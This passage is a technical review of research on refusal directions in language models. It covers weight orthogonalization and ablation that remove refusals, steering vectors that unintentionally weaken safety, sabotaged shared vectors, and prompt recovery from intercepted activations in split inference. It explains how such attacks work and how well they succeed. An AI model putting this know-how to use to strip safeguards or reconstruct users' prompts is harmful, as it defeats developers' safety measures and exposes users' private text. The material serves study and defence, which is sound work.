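Everything in the residual stream gets there through a matrix of weights. Let $W$ be one of these matrices, $t$ its input and $x$ the stream before it adds its output. The stream afterwards is $x + Wt$, and ablating the refusal direction from that gives

$$\big(x + Wt\big) - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top\big(x + Wt\big) = \big(x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x\big) + \big(W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W\big)\,t$$

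where $\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$ is another way to write $\hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)$. If all earlier contributions have already gone through the same treatment, $x$ has no component along $\hat{r}$ and the first bracket is simply $x$. The whole operation then amounts to replacing the matrix with

$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

Removing the $\hat{r}$ component once from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding table, has the same effect as ablating activations throughout every run, because the edited weights can no longer write anything along $\hat{r}$. Arditi and colleagues call this weight orthogonalization, and people use it to make the "abliterated" models they share online.

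The edited model is an ordinary file that runs at normal speed in an inference engine with no functions for reading or changing activations. Removing such functions from every engine would therefore not stop anyone who holds the weights, because they can edit the model with their own software and then load it as usual. Restricting runtime access helps only where the operator also controls which weights the server loads.

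Because of this equivalence, an intruder who can write to activations on a server gets the effect of an abliterated model without altering the weight file. Even an operator who controls the weights would not detect the change by checking that they match the originals.

### One direction or several

The title of the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* can be read in two ways. Later experiments mostly support the reading that each model has a direction whose removal is enough to stop most refusals, but they contradict the reading that refusal consists only of that direction.

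An early correction concerned what "removing" a direction means. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, point out that ablation sets the component along $\hat{r}$ to zero, although zero has no special meaning to a model. Harmless requests may normally have a component well above or below it. They propose moving the component to its average for harmless requests instead:

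$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot x) + \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}\cdot \nu) + \alpha r$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the component takes its usual value for harmless requests, and with $\alpha = 1$, its usual value for harmful ones. (An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, which here is the term with $\nu$.) In the example above, suppose harmless requests average 3 along $\hat{r}$. Plain ablation gives $(2.24, -1.68)$, while the corrected edit with $\alpha = 0$ gives $(2.24, -1.68) + 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.04, 0.72)$, much nearer the original $(5, 2)$.

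Marshall and colleagues tried this on ten open models. The difference between plain ablation and the corrected edit was greatest in a recurrent network, which processes text differently from a transformer. Plain ablation made it output strings of digits and broken words, while the corrected edit produced fluent text that complied with the request. In Llama 3 8B, the setting of $\alpha$ determined fairly reliably whether the model refused, regardless of the request. This account still treats refusal as a single direction, but a model that produces nonsense under ablation is not necessarily resistant to the attack, since a gentler edit along the same direction may work.

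Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the single direction itself. They searched for directions by gradient descent, adjusting a vector until ablating it released harmful answers, adding it caused refusals, and ablating it on harmless requests changed nothing. The search found more than one. It also found whole cones, sets of the form

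$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

where the $b_i$ are several vectors at right angles to each other and every direction in the set controls refusal.

Orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent, because ablating one can change how strongly the other appears in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that do not affect each other when ablated, and found several. Ablating the vectors they found harmed the model's other performance less than ablating the difference of means. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA unmodified, 52.8 with the difference of means ablated, and 56.7 with a direction from the gradient search ablated. Part of the loss in the 2024 results probably came from other information mixed into the averages.

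A hosted steering service could compare customers' uploaded vectors with one known refusal direction. This would catch close copies of that direction, but a vector from elsewhere in the cone could look quite different and still remove refusals.

Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests that involved crime or hate speech, were too vague to answer, or assumed that the model had a body. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

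Adding any of the eleven directions to the activations still had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The manner of refusing varied. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it say briefly that it did not understand.

Joad and colleagues ablated different refusal directions and counted how many previously refused requests each model stopped refusing. Gemma stopped refusing 14% of them when the best direction from a single kind of refusal was ablated, and 81% when the direction was computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds. The corresponding figures were 39% and 70% for Llama 3 8B, and 74% and 87% for an older Qwen model. Using a sparse autoencoder, they traced the pattern to a core of features that all kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a topic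 or style. One vector can still remove most refusals, but it has to capture the shared features.

Removing one refusal direction can stop a model from refusing most harmful requests, which is surprising if models have several such directions. Coalson and Hong tested this on four ordinary chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Without an attack, the models answered between 1% and 2.5% of 200 harmful requests. Ablating the difference-of-means direction raised this to between 60% and 92%. The other directions evidently gave little protection. Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to compliance.

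Coalson and Hong then trained models not to rely on a single refusal direction. In each of ten rounds, they found a refusal direction, ablated it together with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse anyway. In the resulting version of Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. The rate rose from 0% to 97% in a comparison model, whose training had ablated only the latest direction in each round. Models therefore rely on one direction because of how developers usually train them, and they can learn to refuse without doing so. But when Coalson and Hong used gradient descent to find a new direction in the trained model, ablating it still gave a success rate of 17%, compared with 93% for the original model.

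Ordinary training may produce this dependence by teaching models to begin refusals in similar ways. Arditi and colleagues noticed that each model family tends to begin its refusals with one or two stock phrases, such as "I cannot". In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) found that training on the first token of refusals accounts for the resulting direction in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. If every refusal in the training data starts alike, training pushes the activations the same way each time. When the openings were more varied, the changes spread over more directions and ablation was less effective. The study covers only one small model, but its results fit the other findings.

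### An audit of eight open models

Models newer than those in the 2024 study do not all behave alike. In *Breaking Bad*, an audit for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) steered eight open models towards compliance, using two general methods of finding a steering vector. Universal Steering learns the vector from labelled examples, and Representation Engineering takes the main axis along which paired examples differ. Both methods add a multiple of the vector to the activations and do not ablate anything. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered.

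| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed) | 91% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

The audit describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as robust, but its scores of zero mean that the search found no steering strength that worked. At lower strengths the model still refused most requests, and at higher ones it wrote gibberish. A zero from one method proves little, since Phi-4 14B answered no requests under Representation Engineering but 55% under Universal Steering. Another reason for caution is that the recurrent network produced nonsense until Marshall and colleagues corrected the edit. The audit gives evidence that gpt-oss-120B is harder to steer than the smaller gpt-oss model, but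 doesn't show whether ablation or a better vector would succeed.

The larger Llama and Qwen models were more vulnerable than the smaller ones under both methods, so size offered no general protection. The percentages are rough because Agarwal and colleagues used the same model, Grok-4, to help write the requests and to judge the answers.

### Twelve models with the same training

Comparisons between model families leave it unclear how much the direction depends on the training data and how much on chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to an answer. The study used three base models with a billion parameters each, trained on the same data but with different random starting values and a different order of examples. Each base model then received the same safety training in four separate runs that differed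 only in the order of the examples, which produced twelve models.

In all twelve models, ablating the model's own refusal direction made it refuse far fewer plain harmful requests. The rates of non-refusal rose from between 22% and 30% to between 80% and 98%, a factor of 2.8 to 4.3. Ablating a random direction in three of the models, as a control, changed the rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. The automatic judge misclassified many refusals of jailbreak prompts as answers. If it also misclassified refusals of plain requests, the true rates are somewhat lower.

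Ablating a model's own refusal direction had the same effect in every model tested, but the direction itself depended on the base run. Models from different base runs had refusal directions almost at right angles, and ablating one model's direction in another did practically nothing. When models shared a base run, their directions were nearly identical, and ablating one model's direction in another worked about as well on average as ablating that model's own, and at worst 81% as well.

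Chang and colleagues could still transfer a direction from one run to another. They recorded both models' activations on the same texts, found the rotation that best matched one set to the other, and applied it to the direction. On average, the rotated direction was 90% as effective as the target model's own. A rotation fitted to mismatched texts achieved only 4%, so the fitting procedure alone does not explain the result. Some rotated directions worked well even though they were only loosely aligned with any direction the researchers had found in the target model, as one would expect if a model has several directions that control refusal.

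This limits how useful a published vector is to an attacker. A refusal direction from an open model will probably not work on a closed model that another company trained, even if the attacker can inject it. The attacker would first have to read the closed model's activations, either to compute a direction there or to fit a rotation. The danger is greater when a company builds a private model on a published base model, because the direction may then carry over. Chang and colleagues tested that only for models with the same safety data, and a company's own fine-tuning could change the model more.

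### Knowledge the model already has

Ablation removes a component from the activations and adds no information, so an ablated model asked how to do something harmful can only use what it learned in training or guess. The success rates above therefore measure how often the model answers instead of refusing, and do not show that the answers would help anyone.

A model that no longer refuses may still not give a harmful answer. When asked for a bomb tutorial, the edited Gemma 7B wrote what was essentially a recipe for a bath bomb. The edited Llama 3 70B, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, agreed to help and then explained that the Earth is round. To catch such cases, Arditi and colleagues used a safety classifier as well as counting refusal phrases. In their audit, Agarwal and colleagues scored some equally useless answers as successes. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, gave instructions for counterfeiting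 money that included using a fake bill and repeated that step two steps later.

Removing refusals exposes more capability in a stronger model. Benchmark scores are nearly identical before and after ablation, which suggests that it leaves most of a model's knowledge and reasoning in place. However, Arditi and colleagues consider each of their quality measures flawed, and none of these measures tests dangerous skills. If a model could give real help with a cyberattack, its trained refusals may be the only thing that keeps someone who has the weights from getting that help. If the developer had kept the relevant material out of the training data, ablation would not supply it, and the attacker would have to add it, for example by fine-tuning the model on new documents.

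## When steering for another purpose weakens safety

A steering vector meant to change a model's tone, language or output format can also make it answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. A developer may add a vector to make a product more useful, confirm that it does, and never check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Any user can then get harmful answers by prompting the model, without access to its activations.

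Researchers have measured this side effect in open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It ranges from a few percentage points to more than fifty, depending on the vector, the model and the prompt. Researchers disagree about the cause, which matters because the simplest repair assumes that the damage comes from overlap with the refusal direction.

### Features with innocent labels

Many ready-made steering vectors are features from sparse autoencoders, like those Goodfire offered through Ember. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The label therefore describes when the feature is normally active, but not every effect of adding its direction to the model's activations on other text.

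Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested 1,000 features from Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also steered with 1,000 random directions, which represent no concept, and repeated the random steering on Qwen2.5 and Falcon models. They used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, none of which the models answered without steering. A judge model marked answers as harmful or safe, counting nonsense as safe. People checked 100 of the answers marked harmful and agreed with 94 of the judgments.

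The abstract of *The Rogue Scalpel*, as listed for the ICLR 2026 conference, reports that steering in random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%. At a moderate steering strength, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by less than 1%, so the model still worked. Its rate of harmful answers varied widely by topic, at 13% for requests about fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content.

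Features with innocent labels did about as much damage as random directions. Both averaged 4.6% on Llama, though in a closer comparison on a single request the features did 1 to 4 percentage points worse. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model comply with at least one request it had refused. The number that did so for at least five requests was 353 according to the paper's text, but 668 according to a chart caption. For random directions, it was 387. The most damaging features had labels such as "brand identity" and verbs expressing possibility. A "Portuguese" feature made Llama reply in Portuguese, as intended, but also comply with a request it had refused.

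It is hard to predict which feature will break which refusal. The most harmful feature broke refusals on 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked in one category of harm was often no more likely than average to work in another. A developer who tested each feature on a few harmful requests would therefore miss many dangerous combinations of feature and request, which is a problem for any service that offers a menu of features. Korznikov and colleagues tested the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public API, while it was still running, at the service's default strength. The model's response to a request for a scam email began with a refusal but went on to provide the email. An attacker can also combine such vectors into one that works on many more requests.

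### A developer's vector and a user's jailbreak

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests models that a developer has steered to be more useful. The attacker is an ordinary user who sends harmful requests but cannot see or change the steering vector.

One vector made models more compliant. Xiong and colleagues built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with both a refusal and a willing reply. The other made models answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. It came from the average difference between prompts with and without a request for JSON, which gives a direction $u$ of length 1. The edit to an activation $h$ was

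$$h' = h + \big(\bar{z} - h \cdot u\big)\,u$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average component along $u$ in prompts that ask for JSON. Like the corrected edit of Marshall and colleagues, this moves the component to a typical value instead of pushing every activation equally far. It is a fairly gentle intervention, and its purpose has nothing to do with safety.

Compliance steering cut Gemma 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points in the three models tested. The table shows how often two of the models answered harmful requests from a set of 400. CoP is an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request in response to the model's replies.

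| Model | Steering | Request | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | JSON | Plain | 0% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | JSON | CoP | 77% | 88.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | Compliance | CoP | 77% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | Compliance | Plain | 2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Compliance | CoP | 73% | 93% |

Under CoP, Gemma 7B answered 93.5% of requests with compliance steering and 90.3% with JSON steering. But CoP already succeeded most of the time against the unsteered Llama models, so the change for plain requests is more worrying. With compliance steering, a user with no jailbreaking skill could get Llama 3 8B to answer more than a third of harmful requests.

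The evidence for the JSON vector is weaker. Two other automated attacks on Llama 2 gained only 4 and 6 percentage points from it, or two or three requests in a test of 50. On another set of plain harmful requests, JSON steering lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 85% to 70% by one judge model's ratings, and from 90% to 85% by a second's. The two judges' ratings also differed for Llama 3 8B before any steering, giving refusal rates of 25% and 86%. By both judges' ratings, however, each vector reduced refusals in every model. The abstract for the ICML 2026 version of *Steering Externalities* adds truthfulness and better reasoning to the list of steering purposes that can weaken safety.

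Ordinary testing may not reveal that steering has weakened a model's safety. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests, then checked whether other abilities and related safety behaviour survived. Both mostly survived on standard inputs, but the safety behaviour consistently failed when the inputs changed. A developer who tests only fluency, general ability and a standard set of harmful requests could therefore approve a steering vector that makes the model much easier to jailbreak.

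A well-meaning developer may also use a vector that somebody else has sabotaged. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that small changes to a shared set of example texts produced vectors that still had roughly the advertised effect on harmless prompts. With these vectors, models answered 20% to 55% of harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with vectors from the clean texts. Testing the vector on harmful requests exposes the sabotage, but recomputing the vector from the supplied texts does not, because the texts themselves were altered.

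### Nine traits in six models

Contrastive activation addition is another common way to make a steering vector. A model processes the same multiple-choice question twice, once with an answer that shows a trait and once with the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference in activations over many questions.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for nine traits and tested them on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Combined with two simple jailbreak templates, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait.

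A trait's meaning did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but so did steering towards self-awareness. Steering towards coordination with other AIs made jailbreaks harder. Subtracting a vector instead of adding it roughly reversed the effect. The vectors that strengthened refusals also had drawbacks. For example, one for opposition to LGBTQ rights made Qwen models refuse far more harmless requests.

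To explain the differences, Li and colleagues compared each vector $v$ with the model's refusal direction $\hat{r}$. They then fitted a line for each model:

$$\text{change in success rate per unit of steering} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat{r})$$

For Qwen2.5 7B and one of the jailbreak templates, the slope $\gamma_1$ was about $-125$. At that slope, a vector whose cosine with the refusal direction is $-0.1$ raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points more per unit of steering than a vector at right angles to that direction. Overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B.

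Each line has only nine points, one per trait, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the relationship was statistically significant in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and request type, and Qwen2.5 3B followed the usual pattern on plain requests and with the other template. Overlap with the refusal direction is a useful warning sign for vectors of this kind.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow task, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a steering vector can transfer this misalignment to a model without that fine-tuning.

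They fine-tuned six models on insecure code and ran each one and its original on identical prompts. They used the average difference in activations between the two as a steering vector, which they scaled up and added to the original model's activations. A developer is unlikely to steer towards insecure code on purpose, but might unknowingly extract a vector from a model fine-tuned on bad data. The table gives the share of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT that received a harmful and coherent answer.

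| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (coding version) | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

Steering weakened safety more than the fine-tuning used to derive the vector in all six models. The comparison is not quite even, because the scaled-up vector applied the average change more strongly than fine-tuning had. Cao and colleagues also set a low threshold for harm on these requests, counting any StrongREJECT score above zero. But the steered models had even higher rates of harmful responses, from 15% to 62%, on a second set of requests where only the worst rating counted.

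Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate in Qwen3.5 27B. Both sets of test requests ask directly for harmful help. Emergent misalignment originally meant bad behaviour in response to open-ended questions, and a model can behave that way while still refusing direct requests for harm. These experiments are therefore better evidence that steering weakens refusals than that it changes a model's behaviour more broadly.

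A low rate under strong steering can also be misleading, because the model may be incoherent rather than safe. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate rose to 37% as the steering got stronger, then fell to zero at the highest strength, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

### Overlap or a general disturbance

Li and colleagues attribute the damage to overlap with the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues reject that explanation for their features. The 30 most damaging features had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction, while two random directions in Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, positive or negative. Features that overlap so little with the refusal direction can hardly work by cancelling it. If they did, we would also expect a feature that broke one refusal to break many others.

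Korznikov and colleagues suggest instead that steering disrupts the later computation that produces a refusal. A large enough push in almost any direction moves activations away from the values the model normally handles, so some refusals fail. This fits the low and scattered success rates of random directions, but it doesn't explain why some of Li and colleagues' vectors made jailbreaks harder or why reversing a vector reversed its effect.

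The two explanations are compatible because the studies tested different vectors. All 30 features were nearly at right angles to the refusal direction, so they cannot show what happens when a vector overlaps with it substantially. Plausibly, a general disturbance causes occasional failures with almost any vector, and overlap with the refusal direction causes the large, systematic changes. Steering also does not always do damage. In one of Cao and colleagues' controls, a vector from fine-tuning on secure code produced no harmful answers to either set of requests, and nearly all the answers were coherent. But Cao and colleagues did not give the vectors equal lengths, so this one may have had a weaker effect because it was shorter.

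Xiong and colleagues propose a more specific explanation: steering weakens safety by changing how an answer begins. They compared the token probabilities of steered and unsteered models and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. A model that starts with "Sure" or an opening bracket, where it would normally write "I cannot", tends to go on to answer the request. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on stock refusal openings shapes the refusal direction, and it could explain why a formatting vector affects safety.

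Their other evidence is less convincing. Steering appeared to move about 60% of harmful prompts into the region of harmless ones on a two-dimensional map of the activations. Such maps distort distances, and Xiong and colleagues describe theirs as only illustrative.

### Removing the overlap before steering

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, a developer could remove that overlap in advance by applying directional ablation to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. This leaves the model's own refusal component intact. Li and colleagues tried this on all their vectors. The average size of the change in attack success rate, whether up or down, shrank by 11% in the smallest model and by 15% to 25% in the others. For Qwen2.5 14B with one jailbreak template, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

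That improvement is small for a factor that seemed to explain most of the differences between vectors. But a correlation can be strong even if the measured direction causes only part of the effect. Vectors that oppose this direction may also oppose other refusal directions, such as those Wollschläger and colleagues found, and subtracting one leaves the others. Li and colleagues add that later layers may turn the remaining vector back into something that affects refusal.

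Two of the same researchers then looked for a better direction to remove. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, used gradient descent to find a direction $b$ whose removal from the vector best restored refusals:

$$\min_b L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{false refusal}} \le \varepsilon_f$$

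$L_{\text{safety}}$ measures how much less likely the steered model is than the original to begin answering a harmful request with typical refusal words. The other two conditions limit how far the intended effect may change and how many extra harmless requests the model may refuse. After removing $b$, Li and Kasneci stretched the vector back to its original length. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three traits and seven kinds of request, from plain ones to automated jailbreaks.

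| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 45% of the increase in Qwen2.5 14B but only about 15% in the other two models. For the worst combination of trait and attack on Llama, removing the known direction left the success rate at 51%, while removing the learned direction reduced it to 8%. The learned repair also worked against three automated attacks that were not used in the search. On average the vectors kept 88% to 113% of their intended effect, depending on the model, and false refusals on borderline harmless requests rose by at most about 3 percentage points over the unsteered model. Without the two limits, false refusals in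 one test on Llama rose by 50 points.

The mechanism of the learned repair is less clear than its effects. In Qwen2.5 7B, most attacks succeeded less often with the repaired vector than on the unsteered model, whether Li and Kasneci added the vector or subtracted it. Removing a harmful component should only return the success rate to that of the unsteered model, not lower it further. If the repaired vector instead pushed the model towards refusal when added, subtracting it should push the model away from refusal.

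The repair also has to be learned separately for each vector. When Li and Kasneci averaged the directions learned for three traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, the increase in success rate fell from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points, so more than 40% of it remained. Each search took 90 minutes to two hours on a data-centre chip. That is manageable for a company with one fixed vector, but a service with thousands of features would need thousands of searches.

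Xiong and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by adding harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples used to build the compliance vector. In Llama 3 8B, plain harmful requests succeeded 5% of the time with the new vector, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% without steering in the same test. Under CoP, the success rate was 76% with the new vector, compared with 93% with the original and 73% without steering. It is hard to tell how much of the benefit survived, because the unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless requests, and the new vector reduced that to 1%.

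None of these studies tested either repair on steering vectors made from sparse autoencoder features or random directions. Subtracting the refusal direction would barely change these vectors, since they overlap with it very little. Removing a learned direction might help, but if the damage comes from pushing activations out of their normal range, removing one direction from the vector and restoring its length would still push them just as far.

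## Intercepted activations and shared caches

Activations also contain information about the person using a model. An attacker who controls a server running part of the model, intercepts traffic between machines, or is another customer of the same service may be able to work out a user's prompt from the activations or change the answer the user receives. The victim is often the user, and the attacker may not care whether the model refuses requests.

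### Why activations do not hide a prompt

Split inference divides a model's layers between a user's computer (the client), which runs the first few, and a server, which runs most of the rest. The client sends activations instead of text and needs little computing power, and the model's owner can keep most of the weights private.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a working system of this kind for Mistral 7B. The client holds the embedding table and the first two and last two of the model's 32 layers, and a rented server runs the other 28. With a network delay of about 80 milliseconds, the system produced 8 to 9 tokens a second. The client's graphics card could run the whole model at about 39 tokens a second, so splitting makes more sense for models that do not fit on the client.

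A list of 4,096 numbers looks nothing like a sentence, and it is tempting to treat activations as a form of encryption. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost surely preserve everything in the prompt. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the final activation vector of the last token when a model with weights $\theta$ processes prompt $s$. For two different prompts $s$ and $s'$, the proof considers the squared distance

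$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

which is zero only if both prompts give the same vector. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough that $h$ must be either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling exactly on such a set, and gradient descent almost surely does not move them onto it. Different prompts therefore give different vectors with probability one. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.

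The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers round them, so two prompts could still end up with the same stored vector. To check, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no matches. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, far above the 0.000001 threshold for a match. Storing the weights at only 4 bits each produced no matches either.

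Someone who has the model's weights can test a guess at the prompt by running it through the model. If the resulting activations match the intercepted ones, the guess is right. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can identify the tokens in order instead of guessing the whole prompt at once. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, this reduces the number of candidates from about $10^{51}$ to at most 1.28 million. With a search that tries likely candidates first, Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token on average.

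Nikolaou and colleagues' method for recovering a prompt needs the activations of every token at one layer. In principle, the last token's activations alone determine the prompt, but the researchers leave it to future work to find an efficient way to recover the prompt from them.

An attacker can also tell whether a reconstruction worked. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran each recovered text through GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and compared the resulting activations with the originals. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong reconstructions than for exact ones. Most mistakes involved common function words, and the method recovered content words almost perfectly.

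### What attackers recovered from split models

Three other studies measured how well a client's text can be reconstructed from the activations it sends. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) attacked ten Qwen3 and Falcon3 models using general questions and patients' messages to doctors. *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) used GPT-2 and 32-token passages from Wikipedia. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) used older Llama and Mistral models with medical notes, legal documents and airline reviews. The table lists the results with no defence applied.

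| Study | Model | Activations taken after | What the attacker has | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang | Qwen3 30B | Layer 5 | Weights | 99.5% of tokens |
| Fan and Wang | Falcon3 1B | Layer 5 | Weights | 92% of tokens |
| Politis and Pappas | GPT-2 | Layer 3 | Public weights | 97.4% of tokens, 43.1% of whole passages |
| Politis and Pappas | GPT-2 | Layer 6 | Public weights | 94.2% of tokens, 13.7% of whole passages |
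| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2 | Last layer | Weights | 97.5% of whole ten-token prompts |
| Noorbakhsh and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Layer 4 | A classifier trained on examples | 84.7% of tokens |
| Noorbakhsh and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Layer 16 | A classifier trained on examples | 81.1% of tokens |
| Cunningham | Mistral 7B | Layer 2 | A classifier trained on about 880 examples | 58.8% of tokens |
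| Cunningham | Mistral 7B | Layer 8 | A classifier trained on about 880 examples | 34.8% of tokens |

The attack takes little compute for a server that has the weights. Fan and Wang estimate that attacking a 100-token prompt takes 20 to 40 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured by token or by whole passage. If errors were independent, an attacker who recovers 94.2% of tokens would get $0.942^{32} \approx 15\%$ of 32-token passages entirely right, close to the 13.7% that Politis and Pappas measured. Nearly every word can therefore leak even when the rate for whole passages is low. Recovery also varies with the type of text. A simpler attack on the same GPT-2 split recovered 63% of tokens from Wikipedia and 65% from source code, but 100% from artificial clinical notes written to a template.

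Cunningham's results suggest that keeping more layers on the client protects the prompt, but those of Noorbakhsh and colleagues suggest that it hardly helps. The difference probably comes from the attackers. Cunningham's classifier had few training examples, and he describes its accuracy as a lower bound. His test set had only 221 tokens, and results varied by about 10 percentage points between runs. Fan and Wang found that recovery from Qwen3 0.6B fell from 99% to 70% as the split moved from layer 2 to layer 7, but in that test the client had also set half of the activation values to zero. Extra layers seem to hinder weak attackers, or those with damaged data, more than they reduce the information available.

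Cunningham's design also relies on the server not having the weights of the client's layers, so an organisation using a public model would have to fine-tune those layers privately. The GPT-2 results suggest that this may not be enough. Politis and Pappas fine-tuned their models before attacking them. From the activations after layer 6, an attacker with only the original public layers recovered 94.2% of tokens, and one with the fine-tuned layers recovered 94.8%. More extensive fine-tuning might protect better, but a server that can obtain activations for text it already knows could train a classifier without having those layers.

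The model's reply is at risk as well as the user's prompt. In a split like Cunningham's, the server computes the activations two layers before the end, and the client produces the reply from them. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) studies this arrangement and assumes an attacker who reconstructs both the prompt and the reply from the activations entering and leaving the server's layers. When the client and server train a model together, the server also handles gradients, which contain further information about the text. Politis and Pappas recovered 13.7% of passages in full from the activations after layer 6, and 37.8% when they added the gradients.

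### Adding noise and limiting information

The simplest defence is for the client to add random noise to the activations before sending them. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their reconstruction still works if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. The noise therefore has to be large enough to make different tokens hard to tell apart, and the server's layers have to work with the same noisy activations.

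Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured this trade-off in Llama 2 7B, split after layer 4. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Noise | Medical: tokens recovered | Medical: perplexity | Legal: tokens recovered | Legal: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 17.3 | 94.7% | 10.0 |
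| Light | 68.7% | 21.4 | 89.4% | 12.3 |
| Heavy | 26.7% | 4,222 | 56.2% | 903 |

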